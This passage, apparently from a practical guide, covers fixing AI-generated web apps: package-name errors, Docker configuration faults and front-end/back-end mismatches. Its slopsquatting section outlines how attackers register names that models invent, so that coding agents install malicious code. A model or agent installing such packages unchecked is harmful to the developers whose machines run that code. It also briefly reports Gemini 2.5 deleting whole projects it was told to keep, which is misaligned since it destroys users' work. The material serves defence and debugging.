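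Most of the reduction in errors came from the documentation. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, the model made 196 errors on its own, and the full system left 114. Removing the documentation raised the count to 177, while removing the compilation check raised it to 132. Someone repairing an application by hand therefore has reason to paste the library's current installation page into the request along with the error message.

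### When the import name differs from the package name

In JavaScript, the name in an import line is normally the name of the package to install, but in Python the two can differ. Code that says `import yaml` needs the package PyYAML, `import cv2` needs `opencv-python`, and `import dateutil` needs `python-dateutil`. Someone who sees "No module named 'yaml'" and types `pip install yaml` is therefore requesting the wrong package.

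Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, measured how often this happens. Six models answered 112 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and their code used 87 different libraries. Four of these (4.6%) matched neither a package on PyPI nor a module that comes with Python. Three were the names above, the fourth was part of a larger library, and none was a hallucination. The three mismatched names appeared 24 times in the models' answers. Only five of those answers included the install command, so a beginner could not have run the others, although the code was correct.

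A package name can also exist on PyPI and still be the wrong one. The library imported as `sklearn` is packaged as `scikit-learn`, and Latendresse and colleagues found that the PyPI package called `sklearn` was deprecated. A successful download is therefore weak evidence that the user has installed the right package. The library's documentation is a better guide to the package name than the import line or the error message.

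### How often models invent packages

A hallucinated package is a worse problem because there is no correct name to replace it with. Researchers usually measure how often this happens by asking models for code and checking every package name in the answers against the registries. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the best-known study of this kind, in which Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models of the 2024 generation on 576,000 pieces of code. In Spracklen's study, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on preventing such names, gives the overall rate as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names.

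Churilov put the same questions, half for Python and half for JavaScript, to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 answers.

| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
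| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

Commercial models have barely improved on this measure since 2024, when the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, was at 3.59%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now performs like the commercial ones, whereas open models averaged 21.7% in 2024. That average covered many models, so one strong result in 2026 is weak evidence about the small models that people run on their own computers.

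For a web application in JavaScript, the rate per answer is more useful than the rate per mention. Between 0.59% and 1.11% of the JavaScript answers contained an invented package, depending on the model. A whole application involves many more packages than an answer to one forum question, so it is more likely to include an invented one. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

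The models Churilov tested answered in plain text and could not look anything up. A coding agent that tries to install an invented package gets a "404 Not Found" error and can choose another, so fewer of these names should end up in a finished project. But the rates may also be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training.

### How import names inflated the count

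The figures above come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, from November 2026. The first three versions gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, mainly because of the Python naming problem. The earlier method collected names from import lines as well as install commands and looked each one up in a list of packages. The line `import yaml` is correct, but such a list has no entry for `yaml`, so the method would count it as an invented package.

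The new version uses a table that maps about 1,157 known import names to their packages. If a name appears only in import lines and the table links it to a real package, it no longer counts as a suspect. If it also appears in an install command, it stays on the list of suspects, because `pip install` fetches whatever package has exactly that name.

Churilov now checks the live registries in two ways and on two different days. Rates of invented mentions fell by about a fifth for every model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The 296 mentions removed included 189 import names, 51 packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old 2025 list, and 44 strings that no registry would accept as a name. Some errors must remain, since the table of import names lacks rare ones.

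Other researchers have found a similar problem with Python's standard library, the modules such as `json` that come with the language. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), counting those modules as packages raised the measured hallucination rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Comparing two published rates therefore requires knowing how each study treated imports.

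### How attackers use invented names

As long as nobody has registered an invented name, the attempt to install it fails and does no harm. Once somebody registers it, the same command downloads that person's code. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Churilov describes how it works:

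1. The attacker asks one or more models a large number of programming questions and collects the package names that do not exist.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under each name. Anyone with an e-mail address can do this, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews a first upload.
3. Later, a developer asks a model a similar question, and the model produces one of the same names.
4. The developer, or an agent working for the developer, runs the install command.
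5. The installer finds a package with that name and downloads it, and the attacker's code runs.

The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly, which they do. Churilov found 104 names that all five models, from four companies, had invented, so a malicious package with one of those names could reach users of any of the models. Running all the questions through the five models cost about $1,160.

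An agent's ability to correct itself offers little protection here, because it relies on an error to notice and repair the mistake. Installation fails with an error if the package name is unregistered, but if an attacker has registered the name, it succeeds and the output shows no sign of a problem.

Invented package names still seem to be registered rarely. Churilov could measure this because the list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public in a repository from April to November 2026. Of the study's 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) gained a package within roughly six months. Names on the public list were registered no more often than the others, although the groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown. One of the 25 packages certainly carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved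 some of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

In August 2026, attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours under plausible names of the kind that models make up (Loupia, 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*). The code ran when a project imported the package, without an installation script, so telling npm to skip such scripts would not have stopped it. A month earlier, Kovacs (2026) described researchers who had used hallucinated names to run their own code through popular AI assistants, in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*.

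Official documentation can contain unclaimed names too. Many companies now publish an `llms.txt` file to guide AI agents around their websites. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers found unclaimed references in such files on 120 domains. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted the researchers' server within an hour after they registered one such package name.

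### Checking a name before installing it

Checking whether a package exists catches only names that nobody has registered. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer, with 300 requests for Python code. Half of the 179 package names its detector flagged were already on PyPI. Some of these are probably cases where the import name differs from the package name. The most common was `pil`, with 36 flags, and `from PIL import Image` is the correct way to load the package Pillow. But anyone who ran `pip install pil` because of that line would get something other than Pillow, so the warning has some use even when the code is right.

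The wording of a request also affects how often a model invents a library. In the same experiment, the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, still gave a flagged name after a retry on 0% to 10% of routine coding tasks, compared with 40% to 73% of requests written to tempt it into inventing something, such as asking for the newest and most capable library for a job. A user who asks for a well-established library is less likely to get an invented one.

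For an npm package, this command prints part of the registry's record without installing anything:

```
npm view express-session time.created maintainers repository.url
```

A package that is a few days old, has one unknown maintainer and links to no source code is unlikely to be a library that a model describes as standard. Raj and Sahu's detector relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub. An attacker can copy a link from a real project, so it is safer to start at the library's own website or repository and check whether its install command uses the same name. If the name appears only in the model's answer, the user should ask for a different library and have the model rewrite the code that depends on it.

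## Configuration errors at start-up

An application with all its packages installed can still fail to start, because it also needs things from outside its code, such as a database address, a database with the right tables and a suitable version of Node.js. An agent's sandbox often supplies these without anyone noticing. These start-up errors fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Typical message or symptom | Usual repair |
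|---|---|---|
| Environment variable read but never set | `client password must be a string`, or a blank on the page | Set it and add its name to `.env.example` |
| Value supplied at the wrong time | A request to an address that contains `undefined` | Supply the value before the build |
| Wrong host name inside a container | `ECONNREFUSED 127.0.0.1:5432` | Use the name that works from inside that container |
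| Missing start script or database set-up file | `Missing script: "start"`, or `relation "bookings" does not exist` | Write the missing file and keep it in the project |
| Wrong version, or a native module that will not build | `gyp ERR!` during installation | Change the version, the container image or the package |

### Settings and host names in containers

Suppose the user asks the agent to put the room-booking application into containers, so that a colleague can start it with one command. The usual tool is Docker Compose, which starts several containers from one file. Each container runs from an *image*, a saved file system, and a *Dockerfile* is the recipe for building one. The agent writes a Dockerfile for each half of the application, and this Compose file:

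```yaml
# room-booking/compose.yaml
services:
  client:
    build: ./client
    ports:
      - "4173:4173"
    env_file:
      - .env
  server:
    build: ./server
    ports:
      - "3000:3000"
    environment:
      - DATABASE_URL=postgres://postgres:${POSTGRES_PASSWORD}@db:5432/rooms
    depends_on:
      db:
        condition: service_healthy
  db:
    image: postgres:16
    environment:
      - POSTGRES_PASSWORD=${POSTGRES_PASSWORD}
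      - POSTGRES_DB=rooms
    volumes:
      - ./server/schema.sql:/docker-entrypoint-initdb.d/schema.sql
      - bookings:/var/lib/postgresql/data
    healthcheck:
      test: ["CMD-SHELL", "pg_isready -h localhost -U postgres"]
      interval: 2s
volumes:
  bookings:
```

A new file, `room-booking/.env`, holds two settings:

```
POSTGRES_PASSWORD=change-me
VITE_API_URL=http://localhost:3000
```

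The `client` part contains a fault, explained in the worked case below. The other two parts are correct, and they show how easily a setting can go missing. Compose replaces `${POSTGRES_PASSWORD}` with the value from the `.env` file beside `compose.yaml`. If the variable is not set, Compose prints a warning, substitutes an empty string and continues, according to Docker's *Ways to set environment variables with Compose*. The shorter form `- POSTGRES_PASSWORD`, which passes on the value from the user's terminal, produces no warning if the variable is not set. The command `docker compose config` prints the whole file with the values filled in, which makes an empty one easy to spot. The output includes passwords, so pasting it into a chat can expose them.

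Outside containers, a setting can also be lost because Node.js does not read a `.env` file unless the start command specifies it (`node --env-file=.env index.js`) or the code loads it with a package such as `dotenv`. The back end can therefore behave as if `DATABASE_URL` were empty even when the user has filled it in correctly.

The address in `DATABASE_URL` uses `db` where a back end running directly on a laptop would use `localhost`. Docker's *Networking in Compose* explains that Compose puts all the services on one private network, where each can reach the others by service name. Inside a container, `localhost` means the container itself. Flavio Copes' *Data and networking* describes the typical mistake, in which a back end looks for PostgreSQL at `localhost:5432` and gets `ECONNREFUSED` because the database is in a different container. Agents can easily make this mistake when they move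 a working application into containers, because `localhost` was correct before the move.

The correct address depends on where the connection starts:

| Program that connects | Address of the database | Address of the back end |
|---|---|---|
| Back end in its container | `db:5432` | (not needed) |
| Database tool on the user's computer | `localhost` and a published port | (not needed) |
| Browser on the user's computer | (never connects) | `localhost:3000` |

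A *published* port is one that Compose opens to the computer outside the containers, using the `ports` lines. The database above has no published port, so a database tool on the laptop cannot reach it, although the back end can. The case in the browser row causes the most trouble. The front-end code comes out of a container but runs in the browser, which cannot look up the name `server`. An agent that correctly writes `db` for the database may also write `http://server:3000` for the back end in the front-end code, and the page then cannot reach it.

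PostgreSQL takes a few seconds to get ready, so a back end that connects at once may stop with `ECONNREFUSED` on the first attempt and work on the second. The `depends_on` and `healthcheck` lines prevent this by making the back end wait until the database is ready. Bitovi's training exercise *docker compose* has learners add the same condition.

### Missing scripts, missing tables and software that will not build

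`npm start` runs the command that `package.json` lists under the name `start`. An agent that launched the server with `node index.js` may have left that entry out because it never needed it, so a user who runs `npm start` gets the error `Missing script: "start"`. The repair is to add one line to `package.json`.

A missing database set-up file takes longer to notice, because the server can start without it and fail on the first query. In the Compose file above, the PostgreSQL image runs `schema.sql` only when the database starts with no stored data, so correcting `schema.sql` later has no effect until someone deletes that data or runs the new commands by hand.

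Some tests would miss this defect. For *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) had 16 models build web applications and tested the applications in a browser. They told the models to save database changes as files in the project. But the testers received the database state along with the code, so an application without a set-up file could still pass.

Version errors and problems with native modules usually make the build fail. A *native module* is a package with parts written in a language such as C++, which must match the operating system and the version of Node.js. If npm cannot find a ready-made copy, it compiles one, which requires Python and a C++ compiler. The `node:22` image includes both, but the smaller `node:22-slim` includes neither. Copying a laptop's `node_modules` folder into a Linux container causes a related error, because the compiled parts are for the wrong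 system. Listing `node_modules` in `.dockerignore` prevents this.

Fixing one configuration error tends to reveal another. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, describe a typical case in which installing a package reveals a missing compiler, the compiler needs a missing system library, and the tests then need a service or a setting. They tested several systems on 200 existing Python projects, favoring projects that an agent had failed to configure in ten steps. Claude Code built a working environment for 71.5% of the projects, and their own system did so for 81.0%. Their system lists what the project requires, writes each successful repair into a script, and runs the script in a fresh environment. A person can do the last two steps by hand.

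A successful build is only weak evidence that an application will start. *SCARFBENCH* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on moving working Java applications from one framework to another. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the best result for whole applications, where 87% of its attempts compiled, 40% started and 12% of the tests passed. Moving an existing application is harder than writing a new one, so the drop may be a different size for new applications.

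### An address that becomes "undefined"

In the original project, a rule in `vite.config.js` sends requests under `/api` to port 3000 on the same machine. Inside the front end's container nothing listens on that port, so the agent removes the rule and has the browser call the back end directly. It also sets the back end to accept requests from a page on another port. `BookingForm.jsx` now contains this line:

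```js
fetch(`${import.meta.env.VITE_API_URL}/api/bookings`, options)
```

The front end's Dockerfile builds the page and then serves the finished files:

```dockerfile
FROM node:22-slim
WORKDIR /app
COPY package*.json ./
RUN npm install
COPY . .
RUN npm run build
CMD ["npm", "run", "preview", "--", "--host", "0.0.0.0"]
```

The last option makes Vite accept connections from outside the container. Without it the page would not load at all.

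The user runs `docker compose up --build`. The build finishes without an error, all three containers start, and the form appears with the right office name at the top. Pressing "Book" shows "Something went wrong". The browser's network panel shows that the request went to `http://localhost:4173/undefined/api/bookings` and returned status 404. The back end's log is empty because no request reached it. The list of rooms fails with a more confusing error about an unexpected `<`. Vite's preview server responds to requests for unknown pages with `index.html` and status 200, so the code receives a web page instead of data.

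Two commands find the cause:

```
docker compose exec client printenv VITE_API_URL
docker compose exec client grep -r "localhost:3000" dist
```

The first prints `http://localhost:3000`, so the variable exists in the running container. The second searches the finished files for that address and prints nothing. The value arrived after the build:

1. Docker runs `npm run build` while it is making the image. `VITE_API_URL` has no value yet, and Vite writes `undefined` in its place.
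2. Docker saves the finished page in the image.
3. Compose starts a container from the image and only now adds the variables from `env_file`. The page is already complete, and nothing reads them.

The office name was still set because it is in `client/.env`, which `COPY . .` copied into the image before the build. If the container had run Vite's development server, with port 5173 published instead of 4173, `env_file` would have supplied the address in time, because that server starts after Compose sets the variables. An application can therefore pass every test in development and break when someone switches to a production build.

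The simpler repair is to put the address beside the office name, in `client/.env`:

```
VITE_OFFICE_NAME=Main Street
VITE_API_URL=http://localhost:3000
```

A repair that needs a `.env` file in the Docker image fails if `.dockerignore` lists the file, because Docker then leaves it out of the build. If `.gitignore` lists it, the repair works for the user but not for a colleague who downloads the project from a Git repository.

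The alternative is `build.args`, which passes values to the build. Docker's *Compose Build Specification* requires a matching `ARG` line in the Dockerfile. In `compose.yaml`, the `client` part becomes:

```yaml
  client:
    build:
      context: ./client
      args:
        VITE_API_URL: ${VITE_API_URL}
    ports:
      - "4173:4173"
```

The Dockerfile needs one more line, above `RUN npm run build`:

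```dockerfile
ARG VITE_API_URL
```

Using one repair is better than using both. Vite gives variables that already exist when it starts priority over those in `.env` files, so an old value in `build.args` would override a corrected `client/.env`.

Either repair takes effect only after the user rebuilds the image with `docker compose up --build`. Running `docker compose restart` reuses the old image, so the page stays the same and the user may conclude that a correct repair did not work. When the application moves to a public server, the user also needs to change the address and rebuild, because `localhost` in a visitor's browser means the visitor's own computer.

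People make the same mistake. In *Unable to access env variable in my vite react app*, a thread on Docker's forum, a developer sets `VITE_BASE_URL` under `environment` for a container whose page had already been built. Like `env_file`, `environment` sets variables when the container starts.

### Vals AI's notes on its benchmark runs

Vals AI, the company that runs Vibe Code Bench, lists this fault in its notes on *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) among the most common errors its staff saw when they read through the models' work. The best models worked out that they needed a `.env` file in the front-end folder or `build.args`. Weaker models tried `env_file`, and often spent many turns on the problem or never solved it. Vals AI classes the error as a Docker networking problem, which could mislead someone looking for a repair, because the network works and only the timing is wrong.

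Installing tools was another recurring problem. The models had Docker and Node.js from the start but had to install others, such as the styling library Tailwind, themselves. Most got the commands wrong on the first try. The best models needed two or three attempts, and the worst spent much of their time on installation.

The notes are undated and do not name the models. They follow a chart of 14 model configurations from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they probably describe these models. However, the notes may be older, because they mention a limit on turns. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, reports that Vals AI had replaced that limit with a time limit by November 2025, when the models under test included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. Krishnan also describes Gemini 2.5 deleting whole projects to start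 again, including the environment files it had been told to keep.

The notes are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model that month, scored 83.52%. An application that does not start scores zero, so at most about one in six of its applications failed to start. In the early 2026 runs, Tran and colleagues found that 14.0% of the applications from the five weakest models never started, and that the top models had no such failures.

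The benchmark's instructions may have contributed to the errors. Tran and colleagues added detailed guidance on environment variables and Docker networking after seeing models fail, and the published prompt allows for a `.env` file in the front-end folder. But its sample Compose file gives the front end its settings through `env_file`, and its sample Dockerfile runs the build, which is the faulty combination described above. The prompt also includes instructions to restart a container after changing code and to rebuild only when packages or the Compose file change. With an image like this one, a restarted container would still serve the old build, so a correct repair would appear not to work.

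### One application built 90 times

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, July 2026) has the most detailed figures on start-up failures. Agents built the same application 90 times from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where a team reviews a finished project by adding cards, moving them between columns and commenting. The specification called for React and Vite on the front end, Node.js on the back end, a SQLite database (stored in a single file), live updates between users and deployment in one Docker container.

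Claude Opus 4.7 built 48 of the applications, Opus 4.6 built 27, Sonnet 4.6 built 10, Gemini 3.1 models built 3 and Qwen models built 2. Five runs used Google's agent Antigravity, and the rest used Claude Code.

One person then tested 14 features of each application. A feature scored 3 if it worked on the first try, 2 if the agent repaired it after one corrective message, and 1 if it stayed broken after repeated messages. The messages described the error and gave no hint about the cause. There were 100 first-try failures:

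| Feature | Failed at first | Repaired (score 2) | Not repaired (score 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker deployment | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Local development set-up | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Moving cards between columns | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| The other 11 features | 28 | 20 | 8 |

Of the 100 failures, 55 occurred in getting the application to run, either in Docker or directly on the computer. The error message alone was enough to repair all 55, which is encouraging for users who can copy an error but cannot read code. The Qwen models produced 7 of the 11 failures that nobody could repair.

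Mehta names two recurring causes. One was a native SQLite module that would not compile in a small container. Runs in which the agent chose a WebAssembly build of SQLite, which needs no compiler on the user's machine, avoided the problem. The other was a web framework that had removed a kind of wildcard route, an address pattern that matches everything. Mehta does not name the framework, but Express made such a change in version 5, where the old pattern `*` stops the server with the message "Missing parameter name". An agent that writes the old pattern but installs the new version gets this error.

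The 44% failure rate for Docker is an average over a particular mix of models, and the rate changed quickly. At the "High" setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, Opus 4.6 got Docker right on the first try in 5 of 26 runs and Opus 4.7 in 18 of 24. Local set-up got worse, with failures rising from 1 of 26 runs to 10 of 24, mostly from package installation. Some of these failures may have come from the test itself, because the tester worked in native Windows while the agents may have run their code in a Linux-like shell on the same computer. Mehta scored any resulting difference as a failure.

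### Reasoning effort and the browser tool

Mehta's main finding is that raising Opus 4.7's effort from "High" to "xHigh" reduced these failures. The number of applications that worked completely on the first try rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18, corrective messages fell from 16 to 3, and the median cost rose by 9% to 29%, depending on the set-up. Giving the agent Playwright, a tool for operating the application in a browser, raised the median cost by 42% at High and 68% at xHigh but left the functional score about the same. A browser tool can't find a fault in a container that won't build, because there is no page to open.

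The experiment tested only this one kind of tool, so the title's "tool access" is too broad. Mehta accepts that a tool for building and starting the container might have caught the faults. The benefit of higher effort was also less consistent than in the headline figures. In six further xHigh runs, Mehta added a one-paragraph request for a polished visual design to the specification. Only one of the six applications worked on the first try, and three failed in Docker. Including these and the matching High runs, 17 of 24 applications worked on the first try at xHigh and 6 of 24 at High, which is still a large difference. Mehta ran the extra batches several weeks later, so the design request may not be the only cause of the poorer results.

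Other studies agree only in part. Tran and colleagues varied the effort setting on 20 applications and saw scores rise for GPT and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Opus 4.6. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025), a test of how well agents set up existing projects in Docker, found that models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, wrote better test scripts but had more failed Docker builds. That result compares different models, so it is weaker evidence of what the effort setting does within one model.

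Tran and colleagues also found that models that used the browser more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72 across 16 models). This does not contradict Mehta, who compared the same model with and without the tool, because stronger models may simply test more.

The two studies differ more sharply on Opus 4.6. In Mehta's study, it usually failed at Docker on the first try, but in Tran and colleagues' study, it was among the top models whose applications all started. One likely reason is that Tran and colleagues instructed the models in the prompt to build and start the containers before submitting. Another is that they supplied a PostgreSQL database, so the models did not need a native SQLite module. The data are not enough to separate the two effects, but telling an agent to run `docker compose up --build` before it finishes takes almost no effort.

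### A start-up checklist

These steps use a copy of the project in a folder with a new name, such as `room-booking-test`. Compose labels stored data with the folder name, so the new name keeps step 5 from deleting the original application's data. The original application should be stopped first because both copies use the same ports.

1. Remove every `.env` file from the copy and create new ones from the README alone. This catches settings that exist only on the first developer's machine.
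2. List the variables that the code reads, and compare them with the `.env` files and `compose.yaml`. This catches a variable that nobody sets. The command below finds most of them in JavaScript, though not those that the code reads in less usual ways.

   ```
   grep -rhoE "(process|import\.meta)\.env\.[A-Z0-9_]+" \
     client/src server --exclude-dir=node_modules | sort -u
   ```

3. Run `docker compose config` and look for empty values and for `localhost` in the back end's database address. This catches a missing password and a wrong host name.
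4. Run `docker compose build --no-cache`. This catches native modules and version conflicts that a saved earlier build was hiding.
5. Run `docker compose down -v`, which deletes the copy's database, then `docker compose up`. This catches a missing set-up file and a back end that starts before the database is ready.
6. Read the first error in `docker compose logs server`. This catches a missing start script, a removed route pattern and a refused database connection.
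7. Open the page with the browser's network panel showing, and make a booking. An address that contains `undefined` means that a value arrived after the build, and one that contains `server:3000` means that the front end is using a name that only containers know.
8. Run `docker compose down` without `-v`, start the application again and look for the booking. This catches a database that stores its data inside a container and loses it when the container goes.
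9. Run the README's commands for starting without Docker, if it has any. This catches a missing `start` entry, an unread `.env` file and a version of Node.js that is too old.

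## Mismatches between the front end and the back end

Even when the database, back end and front end are all running, an application can still have connection defects, where the front end and back end are written with incompatible assumptions about the messages they exchange.

### What the two halves must agree on

*BackendForge* (2026), a test of agents that write back ends, supplies the API contract for each task as an OpenAPI file, a standard format for describing an API. The file lists the addresses, the fields of each request and reply, the status codes and the sign-in method. A second document covers what the file can't easily express, such as who owns a record. The room-booking project has neither, and its contract can break in at least six ways:

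| What differs | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Address or method | The page sends its request to `/api/booking`, but the back end handles `/api/bookings` | "Something went wrong" |
| Field name | The back end sends `user_name`, but the page reads `userName` | A blank where the name should be |
| Format | The back end sends `{"rooms": [...]}`, but the page expects a plain list | A blank page or an empty list |
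| Login token | The page leaves the token out of its requests | Sign-in works, then everything else fails |
| Access rule | The database hides colleagues' bookings | An hour looks free but can't be booked |
| Origin | The back end accepts pages from port 5173, but the page comes from port 4173 | "Failed to fetch" |

A format mismatch can produce wrong data without raising an error. node-postgres converts a PostgreSQL `date` into a JavaScript `Date` set to midnight in the server's time zone. A server on Berlin time can therefore send a booking for 14 December as `2026-12-13T23:00:00.000Z`, and a page that keeps only the first ten characters shows the 13th. Selecting `date::text` in the query avoids this by returning the stored date as a string.

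Recent models still make such mistakes. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models build AI agents, which the benchmark's own programs then call. Claude Haiku 4.5 built a banking agent that required a field called `message`, while the benchmark sent `messages`. The agent returned status 400 with the text "Missing 'message' field in request", which identifies the fault. A slide-making agent by GPT-OSS-120B expected attachments with `filename` and `content`, while the benchmark sent `file_name` and `file_data`. It returned status 422, meaning that the server rejected the data, but the status alone did not show which field was wrong. This one defect caused all 30 runs to fail.

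### Three places to look

The browser's network panel shows what the page sent and received, the server log shows what reached Express, and the database shows what PostgreSQL stored. Express does not log requests by default. These lines, placed above everything else that handles requests in `server/index.js`, make it do so:

```js
app.use((req, res, next) => {
  res.on('finish', () =>
    console.log(req.method, req.originalUrl, res.statusCode));
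  next();
});
```

In the container version of the application, this command prints the stored bookings:

```
docker compose exec db psql -U postgres rooms -c "SELECT * FROM bookings"
```

Each defect leaves a different combination of traces:

| Defect | Network panel | Server log | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong address or method | 404 | 404 | No new row |
| Field name differs in the request | 400, 422 or apparent success | The same status | No new row, or a row with a gap |
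| Field name differs in the reply | 200, with the value under another name | 200 | Correct value |
| Login token not sent | 401, with no cookie or `Authorization` header in the request | 401 | No new row |
| Access rule too strict | 200 with rows missing, or an error | The same status | All the rows, when an administrator looks |
| Origin not allowed | "CORS error" in Chrome | Often an `OPTIONS` line with no `POST` after it | Usually no new row |

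Logs of this kind also help a model repair its own work. In *TeleGen*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash build 101 applications, which passed 61.7% of 647 browser tasks. One round of repair based on the test results raised this to 67.7%. When the model also received a summary of logged clicks, requests and errors, the applications passed 76.2%, and the cost per application rose from $0.28 to $0.41. Repair with the logs fixed 106 tasks that repair without them did not, but it failed 51 tasks that repair without them solved.

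In one case, a model testing the application through a browser could not complete a form for recording customer calls. The log showed that the list of clients had loaded but no client had been selected, so the fault was in the page, not the back end. The repair replaced an ordinary drop-down menu with clickable cards, though a person might have managed the menu without trouble.

### A name that comes back blank

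Suppose the user asks for a list of the day's bookings and who made them. The agent stores the person's name in a column called `user_name` and writes this code:

```js
// server/routes.js
const { rows } = await pool.query(
  'SELECT id, hour, user_name FROM bookings WHERE date = $1',
  [req.query.date]
);
res.json(rows);

// client/src/BookingList.jsx
<li key={booking.id}>{booking.hour}:00 {booking.userName}</li>
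```

Each half of the application follows its own language's naming custom, usually underscores in SQL and capitals in the middle of names in JavaScript. node-postgres passes the column name on unchanged, so the page's code reads a field that does not exist. JavaScript returns `undefined` without raising an error, React displays nothing for it, and a list that should show a time and a name shows only "10:00".

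1. In the network panel, the request has status 200 and the reply is `[{"id":87,"hour":10,"user_name":"Ada"}]`. The name reached the browser, so the page's code lost it.
2. The server log shows the request with status 200, which fits but adds nothing.
3. The database has "Ada" in the row. If the reply had contained no name, this would have been the next place to look. A name in the table would point to the query, and a gap would point to the code that saved the booking.

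The quickest repair is to write `booking.user_name` in the page. Changing the query also works if the new name is in quotation marks, as in `user_name AS "userName"`. PostgreSQL converts names without quotation marks to lower case, so `user_name AS userName` produces `username` and the blank remains. Other screens may depend on the old name, so it is worth searching both folders for it before changing either side.

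A mismatch in the field names a page sends to the back end can damage stored data. If the page sends `userName` and the back end reads `user_name`, node-postgres stores `NULL`. A `NOT NULL` constraint on the column makes PostgreSQL reject the row, so the bug causes an error instead of going unnoticed.

A model's repair can hide a mismatch without fixing it. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who reported the error "firstBatch.items is not iterable". The model added a check that `items` exists and is a list. That stops the crash, but if a back end sends its list under another name, the same check leaves the page empty with no error. It is safer to include the back end's actual reply, copied from the browser's network panel, in the repair request.

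Tufano and colleagues collected problems from code changes, shared chats and interviews. They found 32 cases of wrong parameters in API calls and 9 of mismatched input or output formats. These counts cover all kinds of software. They include only problems that developers noticed, so they probably understate silent mismatches. Mothukuri and Parizi found 18 mismatches between files by comparing code, and none had triggered a type checker, a test or a security scanner.

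### A request that works from the command line but not in the page

An *origin* is the combination of protocol, host name and port, so `http://localhost:4173` and `http://localhost:3000` are different origins. Browsers normally prevent a page from reading replies from another origin, but a server can permit it by adding *CORS* (cross-origin resource sharing) headers to its replies. The container version of the application needs these headers because the page comes from port 4173 and calls port 3000.

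Suppose the agent allowed the wrong port, the one that Vite's development server uses:

```js
app.use(cors({ origin: 'http://localhost:5173' }));
```

The user presses "Book" and sees "Something went wrong". The same request from the command line succeeds with status 201:

```
curl -i -X POST http://localhost:3000/api/bookings \
  -H "Content-Type: application/json" \
  -d '{"roomId": 4, "date": "2026-12-14", "hour": 11, "name": "Ada"}'
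```

The difference is that `curl` does not apply the browser's rule:

1. Because the request contains JSON, the browser first sends a *preflight*, an `OPTIONS` request that asks whether a page from port 4173 may send it.
2. The back end replies that it accepts pages from port 5173.
3. The browser never sends the booking, and the page's code gets the error "Failed to fetch".

When a CORS preflight for a POST request fails, the server log has an `OPTIONS` line but no `POST` line, and the database has no new row from the page. A simple GET request, such as the one for the list of rooms, needs no preflight. It reaches the back end and appears in the log with status 200, but the browser withholds the reply from the page, so a success in the log does not rule out a CORS fault.

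Sending the preflight by hand reproduces the fault without a browser:

```
curl -i -X OPTIONS http://localhost:3000/api/bookings \
  -H "Origin: http://localhost:4173" \
  -H "Access-Control-Request-Method: POST" \
  -H "Access-Control-Request-Headers: content-type"
```

The reply contains `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: http://localhost:5173`. The repair is to change the port in the `cors` line to 4173 and rebuild the image. The origin must match exactly, so `http://127.0.0.1:4173` doesn't match `http://localhost:4173`, even though both lead to the same machine. Express can also serve the built page itself, which puts the page and the API on one origin and removes the need for CORS.

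Allowing every origin with `*` also makes the error go away, but any website can then read the replies. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared answers to common programming questions and reports that people usually recommend the wildcard, while models more often list the permitted origins. But its example of a model's answer uses the wildcard, with a comment advising the reader to restrict it later.

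"Failed to fetch" can also mean that the back end is down or the address is wrong. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of AI agents, recommends checking the request's address first, then the security certificate and the network path, and only then the preflight and the allowed origins. When the front end and back end run on the same laptop, the certificate and network steps rarely matter.

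### Login tokens and access rules

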